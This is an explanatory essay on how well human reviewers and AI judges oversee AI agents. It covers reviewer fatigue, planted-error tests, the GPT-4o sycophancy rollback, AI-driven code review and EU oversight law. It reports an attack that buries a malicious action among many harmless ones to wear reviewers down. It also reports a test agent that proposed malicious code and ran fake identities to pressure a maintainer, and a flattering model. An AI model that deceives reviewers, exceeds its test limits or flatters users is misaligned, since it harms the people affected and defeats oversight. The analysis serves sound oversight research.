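reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is fully reliable up to the 25th request, 60% reliable at the 45th, and 20% reliable from the 65th onward.

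Turan applied this to 125 deliberately difficult agent actions that an AI model had scored for risk. When all of them went to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only the riskiest 64% of actions were sent. Sending more than that tired the reviewer so much that more dangerous actions got through overall.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a cautious system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When a system sent only 26% of them, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions to reach the same success rate.

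These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't fit to data from real people. Anthropic's testers also got worse with more prompts, but they started at about 17%, not 100%. If real reviewers are like them, cutting the number of prompts won't help much unless it also makes people read each one more carefully.

Three simulated reviewers in Turan's data also disagreed about which actions were risky. They labeled the 125 actions with only moderate agreement, a kappa of 0.52. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe. All three were language models told to play a cautious, a pragmatic or a compliance-minded reviewer, so their labels show how much a verdict can depend on a reviewer's tolerance for risk, but not how much people disagree. A company that uses a classifier chooses one level of tolerance for all its users, unless it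 lets them change the rules.

### Reviewing plans and high-stakes changes

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in words, and the user sees it before the agent starts. But people also reject plans because they want a different design, so we can't conclude from the higher rate that they catch dangerous steps more often when reviewing plans.

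A plan can also leave out the step that matters. "Clean up old branches" sounds harmless, and the user may not find out that it means deleting colleagues' work from a shared server until the agent runs the command. When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, they can choose to have it carried out in auto mode, so that the person decides what the agent should do and the classifier checks how the agent does it. This division makes sense given what each seems to be good at, but the experiment with the paid testers didn't include plans.

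Experienced users seem to be moving in this direction on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from about 5% of the agent's turns to 9%.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that people have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. However, people most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so they weren't necessarily watching for danger. A rise in automatic approval isn't always a sign of trust, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

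In Codex, an automated reviewer called Auto-review can leave few decisions to people. In an example that Trębacz and colleagues give from OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have required human approval in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. A person can give three requests far more attention than 720, but won't see any dangerous action that Auto-review approves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless.

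Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. People missed 86% of dangerous commands in an experiment, but an engineer responsible for a live database knows the system, has a lot to lose and may see only a few such requests a week. The engineer also knows whether "clean up the database" was meant to include deleting last year's orders, the kind of question the classifier tends to get wrong.

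When such changes are rare, having both the engineer and the classifier review them takes little extra work and can prevent a serious loss. We don't know how many mistakes the engineer would catch, because Anthropic's testers had none of these advantages. An organization could measure this by planting errors and counting how many the engineer catches.

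## Observations of deployed systems

Researchers who plant errors in an experiment know how many there were to catch, but in a live system, an error that every reviewer missed goes undetected until it causes trouble. Suppose a company's reviewers rightly reject 30 bad changes in a month, and 10 of the changes they approved later turn out to be bad. Their catch rate appears to be 30 out of 40, or 75%, but if another 60 bad changes are still running unnoticed, the true rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%.

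Field data still show things that experiments can't, such as how people behave over months when the work is their own, and what an organization does when it has more output than its staff can check. They also include failures that no researcher thought to test for. But they seldom establish cause, because several things usually change at once and nobody assigns them at random. The Claude Code users in the previous section, for instance, chose for themselves whether to approve actions manually.

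### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Just after the withdrawal, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

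OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover things such as whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the company's written guidelines (the Model Spec) and liked by users. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

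A small shift in weights can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. Suppose the main signal gives the candid answer 8 and the flattering one 7, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. With a 10% weight on user feedback, the candid answer scores higher, 7.7 to 7.2. With a 30% weight, the flattering answer does, 7.6 to 7.1. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

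Before the release, OpenAI had several sources of evidence about the new model, and each stood in for something it couldn't measure directly:

| Measure | What it recorded | What it stood for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings in training | Whether a user liked an answer at the time | Whether the answer was good for the user | Became part of the reward |
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of tasks, including math, coding and chat | How useful the model would be | Generally good |
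| A/B test with a small group of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Whether users were better off with the update | Users seemed to like it |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether malicious users could do direct harm | Whether the model was safe to release | Didn't block the release |
| Expert testing | How the model came across in long conversations | Whether it behaved as the Model Spec intends | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

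Only the expert testers gave a warning, and it was vague. Sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of their testing, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test that measured sycophancy, and it chose to trust the favorable numbers over the testers' unease.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it counted thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on it. A short test also gives little evidence of whether people still like the flattery after a month. In its first account, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

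The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late Sunday night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. It started restoring the previous version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

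Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts. That seems right, but the thumbs ratings and the A/B test were also human feedback, so the case doesn't show that human judgment beats automated measurement. Ordinary users and expert testers disagreed, probably because they were judging different things. A user rates the answer in front of them, while the testers had spent a long time with the model and knew the written standard it was supposed to meet.

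One correct warning also doesn't show how reliable the testers are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, but it doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about most of those updates, the company had some reason to discount this warning.

The cause isn't certain either. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. It had also seen cases in which the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal, changing nothing else, would have tested that signal's effect directly, but neither account mentions such a test.

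OpenAI said it would block future releases over behavior problems even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback. In its first account, it also said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction may be a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but it takes longer to measure, and people can stay satisfied with advice that is bad for them.

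### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have become part of the product). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

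The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

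| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

At least 52% of pull requests had both human and AI review, since the later shares for the two add up to 152%. But human reviewers had become more likely to approve a change without writing anything. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that they had little extra time for careful reading, though a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

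The percentages also do not show that human work increased. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. By the table's shares, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, one in ten pull requests with a commented human review took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merging. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times for pull requests as a whole recovered because more of them skipped this kind of review. Toward the end of the study, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

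### Why an unchanged reversal rate doesn't settle the matter

The proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and it didn't rise for individual developers when they started using AI. It might have risen if the thinner human review had let through many more bad changes. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

However, the reversal rate can fall while the number of reversals rises, and customers are affected by the number of bad changes that reach them. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the estimates imply 1.4 times as many reversals and 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer, so the reversal rate would fall by about 22%.

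Counting reversals also captures only the mistakes that somebody notices and chooses to undo. If a coding agent speeds up a page by deleting the check on who can see a customer's records, nobody has a reason to reverse the change until one customer sees another's records. Even then, a developer might restore the check in a new change that keeps the page fast, which doesn't count as a reversal. The measure also misses outages and code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

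To catch some of these cases, the researchers looked at what developers did in the week after a change was merged. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the codebase, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repair work. However, bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers had no access to the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones from AI-written code.

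The result fits several explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. Defects may also be building up undetected. AI use, the models and the company's review rules all changed in the same months, and He and colleagues do not claim to know how much each contributed to the changes in review. They also consider the company an unusually favorable setting because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

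A company could give engineers a random sample of the changes its AI reviewer approved, with enough time to read them properly. The serious defects they found would give a minimum estimate of what the AI reviewer misses.

### How teams supervise deployed agents

Other organizations have kept people more closely involved, according to *Measuring Agents in Production*, a survey of agent developers by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). They collected 306 valid responses between July and October 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. Their main results concern the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

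According to the paper's summary, 74% of these systems depend primarily on human evaluation, but the evidence for this is thin. Only 31 respondents answered the question, so the figure represents 23 systems, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 88%. Respondents could also select any number of methods, so the answers show that 23 teams used human evaluation, but not how many relied mainly on it. Sixteen used AI judges or similar checks, and about 12 of those also used human evaluation.

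Human evaluation was also a broad category, covering expert review, crowdsourced ratings and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. A team that tested its agent thoroughly before launch and then stopped checking it would count the same as a team whose experts approve every answer.

Survey respondents also reported how many steps an agent can take before it needs input from a user. Of the 60 who answered, 41 (68%) said ten or fewer, and 28 (47%) said four or fewer. These limits give a person a chance to notice a mistake early, but they also cause more interruptions. An agent that pauses after every four steps stops about ten times in a 40-step task, and frequent requests wear reviewers down. An agent may also stop for input without seeking approval, for example to ask which customer the user meant.

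Every interviewed team that used an AI judge combined it with human review. In two of the systems, one handling insurance claims and the other supporting cloud engineers, the judge rates its confidence in each output. Experts review the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

The random sample is the only way these teams would find errors the judge makes confidently, since checking only the doubtful outputs would never reveal them. Suppose a judge is confident about 900 of 1,000 outputs, and experts check 45 of the 900 at random. If they find two errors, the best estimate is that about 40 of the 900 are wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from about 5 to 135, but it narrows as checks accumulate from week to week.

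Many teams also limited the harm an unnoticed mistake could do. One agent that diagnoses failures in computer systems can read information and propose a repair, but an engineer has to carry it out. Another tests its code changes in a copy of the system before they go live. About half of the surveyed systems served a company's own employees, who can report a bad answer to the people who built the agent.

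Agents still in research or at the prototype stage tended to run for more steps without a person than deployed agents did. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately limit their agents' autonomy to make them reliable. The interviews support this, but the survey numbers could also arise because agents for simple tasks with few steps are easier to deploy. The researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks and events, and the answers are now more than a year old, so they describe cautious early deployments better than current practice.

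### A malicious change that people stopped

In July 2026, human review kept an AI agent from putting malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent was in a cybersecurity test conducted by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organizations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

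In the most serious case, the agent proposed a malicious change to the project's code and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The warning depended heavily on chance. According to Reuters (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had no responsibility for the project, noticed the proposed change and posted a public warning. He had been looking for open-source work to improve his résumé after more than 20 internship applications had failed.

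Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied to Demir with detailed explanations of why he was wrong. He told Reuters he began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion. It confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons.

Demir had several advantages that reviewers often lack. He knew enough to recognize the danger, had time to investigate, and consulted a source other than the agent's explanations. The maintainer had the authority to refuse and apparently had no production target that discouraged refusal. An AI judge also helped, but as an adviser to someone who was already suspicious.

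The incident shows that reviewers can stop a determined and deceptive agent, but not how often they would. One catch in one attempt is a catch rate of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have accepted the change without Demir's warning. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* treats the same incident as a reason to doubt how much protection human approval provides, and a single case is consistent with that view too.

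The test also differed from an ordinary deployment. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. Some of the agents also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete without breaking its limits. But the maintainer and Demir didn't know about the test, so their part in the incident wasn't staged.

AISI discovered the problem through automated security monitoring, which flagged unusual data traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It plans mainly technical improvements, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. If these had been in place, the malicious change might never have reached a maintainer.

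### Amazon's case against routine approval

Amazon's security leadership has argued that companies shouldn't count on this kind of vigilance when the same person has to approve many actions in a row. Lyons (2026) interviewed Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, in June for *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes him as saying that reviewers start out doing a good job, then do an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

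Brandwine's evidence was an analogy to a new emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm at first, stops hurrying after weeks of false ones, and then doesn't hurry when an alarm is real. He connected this to the normalization of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual way of working. The reports of the interview contain no measurements of how Amazon's reviewers perform.

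Other evidence supports part of Brandwine's claim. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start, so they never did as well as Brandwine describes.

If reviewers become careless because nothing bad seems to follow, showing them the errors they have let through might help. Programmers in the coding experiment got such feedback and improved during the experiment.

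Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells services for running AI agents, and customers can run far more of them if nobody has to approve each action. The Next Web presents Google, Microsoft and IBM as moving in the same direction. Their executives' statements show where the industry is heading but add no data on how well human reviewers perform.

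Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes internal Amazon documents that pointed to a trend of incidents connected with AI-assisted code changes. Amazon responded by requiring additional reviews by senior engineers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Brandwine, who objects to approving agents' actions over and over. A senior engineer who examines a limited number of code changes has more knowledge and may have more time.

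The incidents show how hard it is to identify the cause of a failure in a deployed system. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. In another case, covered by the newsletter Last Week in AWS, the Financial Times attributed an outage of an Amazon cloud service in China to AI, while Amazon blamed user error and badly configured access controls. Both explanations can be true, because an agent can take a destructive action that a person should never have given it permission to take. The company can then attribute the incident to either the AI or the user.

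Brandwine's alternative to routine approval is "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it was working for. That employee remains responsible if the agent causes an outage. Amazon also forbids certain destructive actions outright, sets a maximum level of access for each agent and narrows that access further for each task.

Employees who know they will be held responsible may be more careful about what they ask an agent to do, and the logs help to establish what happened. Neither will stop an agent that tries to delete a live database in the middle of the night, but the limits on its access might.

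## Legal requirements for human oversight and what they secure

Amazon can decide how closely people supervise its agents, but EU law will make human oversight compulsory for some uses of AI. Legal texts are good evidence of what companies and public bodies have to do, but they don't show whether the overseers catch errors. A hospital can give a trained radiologist full authority to overrule an AI system, as the law requires, and still not know how many wrong suggestions the radiologist accepts.

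### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and others are part of products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A tool that suggests students' grades could qualify, but a coding agent that edits a shop's web page normally wouldn't. Article 14 therefore doesn't apply to most of the approval requests described in earlier sections.

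Providers can also exempt a system in one of the stand-alone fields if they judge that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports a person's assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that, because of automation bias, a system meant only to support a decision can end up making it in practice, and that no authority checks the provider's judgment before the system goes on sale.

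*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border control. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches, but they will both confirm 20% if the same lookalikes fool them.

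The company that uses a system, called the deployer, has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| People | Make effective oversight possible | Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Operation | Build in safeguards, or specify ones for the deployer to apply | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |
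| Automation bias | Enable overseers to stay aware of it | No explicit duty |
| Signs of serious risk | Design the system so that people can stop it | Suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities |

This division gives the duty on automation bias to the provider, who controls the screen the overseer looks at. But the deployer sets the workload and deadlines, which also affect how readily people defer to the system. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer's duty to provide training and support should cover automation bias too. They also warn that providers may try to raise awareness just by adding a notice to the instructions, which they think wouldn't be enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

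Warnings can make an overseer distrust a system so much that they overturn its correct outputs. The law does not mention this bias. When the system is accurate, these wrong reversals can outnumber the errors the overseer fixes.

### When the duties start to apply

Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 yet. The original deadline for most high-risk systems was August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and postponed the deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. Some systems already on the market will have a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

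*The EU AI Act* (Data Protection Report, 2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that will specify how providers can comply. Those standards could require a test of whether oversight works, or only a description of it.

### When a person's part is too slight to count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person consents. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

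A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on every result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency scored people on how likely they were to repay a loan, and banks almost always refused to lend to those with low scores. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that this can be true even when someone at the bank has real power to decide otherwise.

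They conclude that complying with the AI Act doesn't settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. A bank could have a trained loan officer with an override button, as Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require, and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if the score is decisive.

The judgment doesn't set a percentage at which the officer's role becomes too small. Frequent agreement with the score doesn't prove that the role is too small, because an officer who studies every file independently will usually agree with an accurate score. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision.

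### Proving that oversight failed

Article 14 has a similar problem of proof. Suppose a radiologist accepts an AI's wrong reading of a scan. The radiologist might have made the same mistake without the AI, so one case rarely shows that automation bias was the cause. Showing this usually requires evidence from many decisions, ideally from an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could check the system's logs for signs of hasty review, such as 400 approvals in an hour, an average of nine seconds each.

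Companies may offer weak evidence of human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* describes teams that point to an organizational chart, which can show who holds the job but not whether that person has the time or authority to do it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, a 2025 position paper, sets out possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but only an experiment can show whether people press it when they should.

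### Ben Green's case against human oversight policies

Green (2021) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requirements like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found three kinds of rule. One restricts decisions made solely by a machine, as Article 22 does. Another requires that officials be able to override the algorithm at their discretion. The third requires officials' involvement to be meaningful, which usually means they need enough authority and knowledge to change the result.

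All three assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, but Green's evidence suggested that they usually can't. People often defer to the algorithm, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse or introduce their own biases. His evidence is older than today's AI agents, but the coding testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, so there is no reason to think the problem has gone away.

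Override rates alone can be misleading because they don't show whether reviewers were right to agree with a system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers could therefore have corrected its errors in at most 5% of cases. If the system were wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, 50 overrides would fix only half of its errors, even if every override were justified.

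Green also argues that such policies legitimize flawed systems. When critics object that an algorithm makes mistakes, the agency replies that an official has the final say, then adopts the algorithm without fixing it. In the 2016 Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, provided the score didn't determine the sentence. The court treated judges' discretion as a reason to allow the score, although nobody had shown that judges could tell when it was wrong.

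Green's argument is persuasive where officials have no evidence that oversight works. It doesn't show that every oversight policy does harm, because without the policy an agency might have adopted the same algorithm with no review. His concern remains current in the United States, where human review is becoming the default safeguard for AI in government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

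### Proof before deployment

Green would require agencies to justify algorithms before using them. Suppose a benefits agency wants an algorithm to flag possible fraud. It would first have to show why it should use an algorithm at all. If it planned to rely on caseworkers to catch false accusations, it would need empirical evidence that they can. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only if it was approved. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, so people wrongly accused of fraud wouldn't have to demonstrate the problem afterward.

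One objection to testing each oversight arrangement is the cost. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing a possible gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require it for every high-risk system. The objection is weaker for an agency that makes a million decisions with the same system than for a small firm that makes fifty.

A harder problem is that some decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so an overseer should object. But the employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's threshold. Someone has to decide which selections are unfair before anyone can measure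 how many of them an overseer catches.

A test before deployment can go out of date as cases change or reviewers tire, so an agency would need to repeat it. Public approval has limits too, because a majority may accept a system whose mistakes fall mainly on a minority. While an agency gathers evidence, it keeps using its old process, which may be worse than the new one. Both will make errors, so a fair test would compare them.

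### What effective oversight needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached conclusions close to Green's. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, and the freedom to overrule them. They also need "fitting intentions", the researchers' term for actually trying to prevent harm.

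The paper rejects several common assumptions, including that reviewers with formal authority also have it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

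Another rejected assumption is that reviewers will want to correct the system. Under Australia's Robodebt program, welfare staff were supposed to check automated debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management had set targets for how many went out. More training on automation bias would have done little to change those targets.

The EDPS also cites a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Even an attentive, well-informed reviewer can therefore let discrimination through.

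The paper also denies that explanations reliably improve oversight or that a reviewer can make up for a defective system. The EDPS chose the paper's cases to illustrate how oversight fails, so they can't show how often it fails. The paper calls for standard measures of how well oversight works, and for public evaluation and approval before deployment.

### Four reasons to involve a person

So far the question has been whether reviewers catch errors, but laws may require a person for other reasons. Suppose a bank's system refuses a woman a loan because its records attribute a stranger's unpaid debt to her. A human reviewer could serve four aims:

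- **Accuracy:** the reviewer notices the mistake before the refusal goes out.
- **Accountability:** someone has to explain the refusal, answer for it and put it right.
- **Contestability:** she can show that the debt isn't hers to someone with the power to change the decision.
- **Respect:** a person considers her as an individual before making a decision that affects her life.

Catch rates directly measure only accuracy. If an AI judge stopped 90 of 100 wrongful refusals and a loan officer stopped 60, with equal false alarm rates, the AI judge would be the better check. But ten people would still be wrongly refused loans, and the 90% catch rate would not show whether they could get those decisions reversed.

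Contestability needs its own measurements, such as how many people with a valid complaint win their appeal and how long the appeal takes. For accountability, we would check whether anyone can explain the decision and whether the bank has to compensate the applicant. Respect is harder to measure because people disagree about what it requires, and experiments on reviewers can't settle that disagreement. Some people would accept more errors in return for a human decision, while others would find a correct decision more respectful.

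The reviewer's performance still matters for all four aims. A loan officer who confirms a refusal every nine seconds hasn't considered any applicant as an individual and can't honestly explain the decisions. An appeal to that officer would achieve very little.

### How reviewers take the blame

Holding someone accountable for a system can be unfair if they have little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

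In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The driver was at fault, but US investigators also found that Uber hadn't done enough to ensure that she supervised the car. Blaming only the driver would have left the next one with the same monotonous job and temptation to look away. Green reports that blame shifts in a similar way to the people who operate government algorithms. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work.

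Amazon holds an employee responsible for an agent's actions, which carries this risk if the employee can't realistically monitor the agent. The practice is more reasonable when the employee chooses the task and sets the agent's permissions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that the builders and deployers of agents should share responsibility for oversight with the user. A company could apply this by asking, after each failure, whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to prevent it.

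### Could an AI judge meet these duties?

An AI judge can't be the overseer that Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require, because both refer to "natural persons". For the same reason, two AI systems can't replace the two people who have to confirm a biometric match. Adding a second automated system also wouldn't take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because the decision would still be fully automated.

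However, an AI judge can help the overseer. Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the system, and overseers must be able to detect anomalies. A judge that flags refusals based on doubtful debt records could make anomalies much easier to detect. The overseer would still need to be able to examine cases the judge hasn't flagged, or they would miss any problems the judge missed.

A bank could therefore breach Article 26 by replacing a reviewer who catches few errors with an AI judge that catches most of them. That makes little sense for accuracy alone, but it is easier to defend if the law is also meant to keep someone answerable, because an AI judge can't pay compensation or lose its job. In that case, the law should ensure that the person can answer for the decision, and requiring someone to fill the role doesn't do that.

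### Rules that would test the reviewer

A regulator could require evidence of performance, starting with a minimum catch rate. Airport security already has a way to measure this, called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts images of fictional weapons and other threats into screeners' X-ray scans, then tells the screeners whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep reviewers alert. A bank could do something similar with invented loan applications that contain known errors.

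To be 95% confident that a team catches more than 80% of such errors, a regulator would need to see it catch at least 87 of 100 planted ones. A team whose true catch rate is 90% would pass this test about seven times in eight. The regulator would also have to count how many correct decisions the team overturns.

The planted errors should come from the regulator or an independent auditor, because a company that chose its own would have a reason to make them easy to catch. They also have to resemble the system's real mistakes, including any that nobody has noticed yet. Random audits of ordinary decisions can help find these unnoticed mistakes, but only after the decisions have affected people. Planted errors work best where the right answer is clear, as with a debt that belongs to someone else, and are less useful for judging whether a hiring decision was fair.

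A limit on workload would be simpler to enforce. In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) proposes hard caps on the number of cases a reviewer handles each day, a ban on approving cases in batches, and rotation between types of task. The argument is theoretical and assumes that tools can't fundamentally change how much a person can check. The experiment with more informative approval prompts raises some doubt about that assumption, since people who saw those prompts caught more dangerous requests, though they also took longer.

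A cap on how many cases each reviewer may check also needs a rule for the cases left over. If a system produces 1,000 refusals a day and each reviewer may check 50, the bank needs 20 reviewers. With only five, it could obey the cap and send out 750 refusals unchecked, unless the law required it to hold them back. Even with enough staff, the cap would guarantee only that reviewers had time. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so a regulator would still need planted errors to test whether reviewers used that time well.
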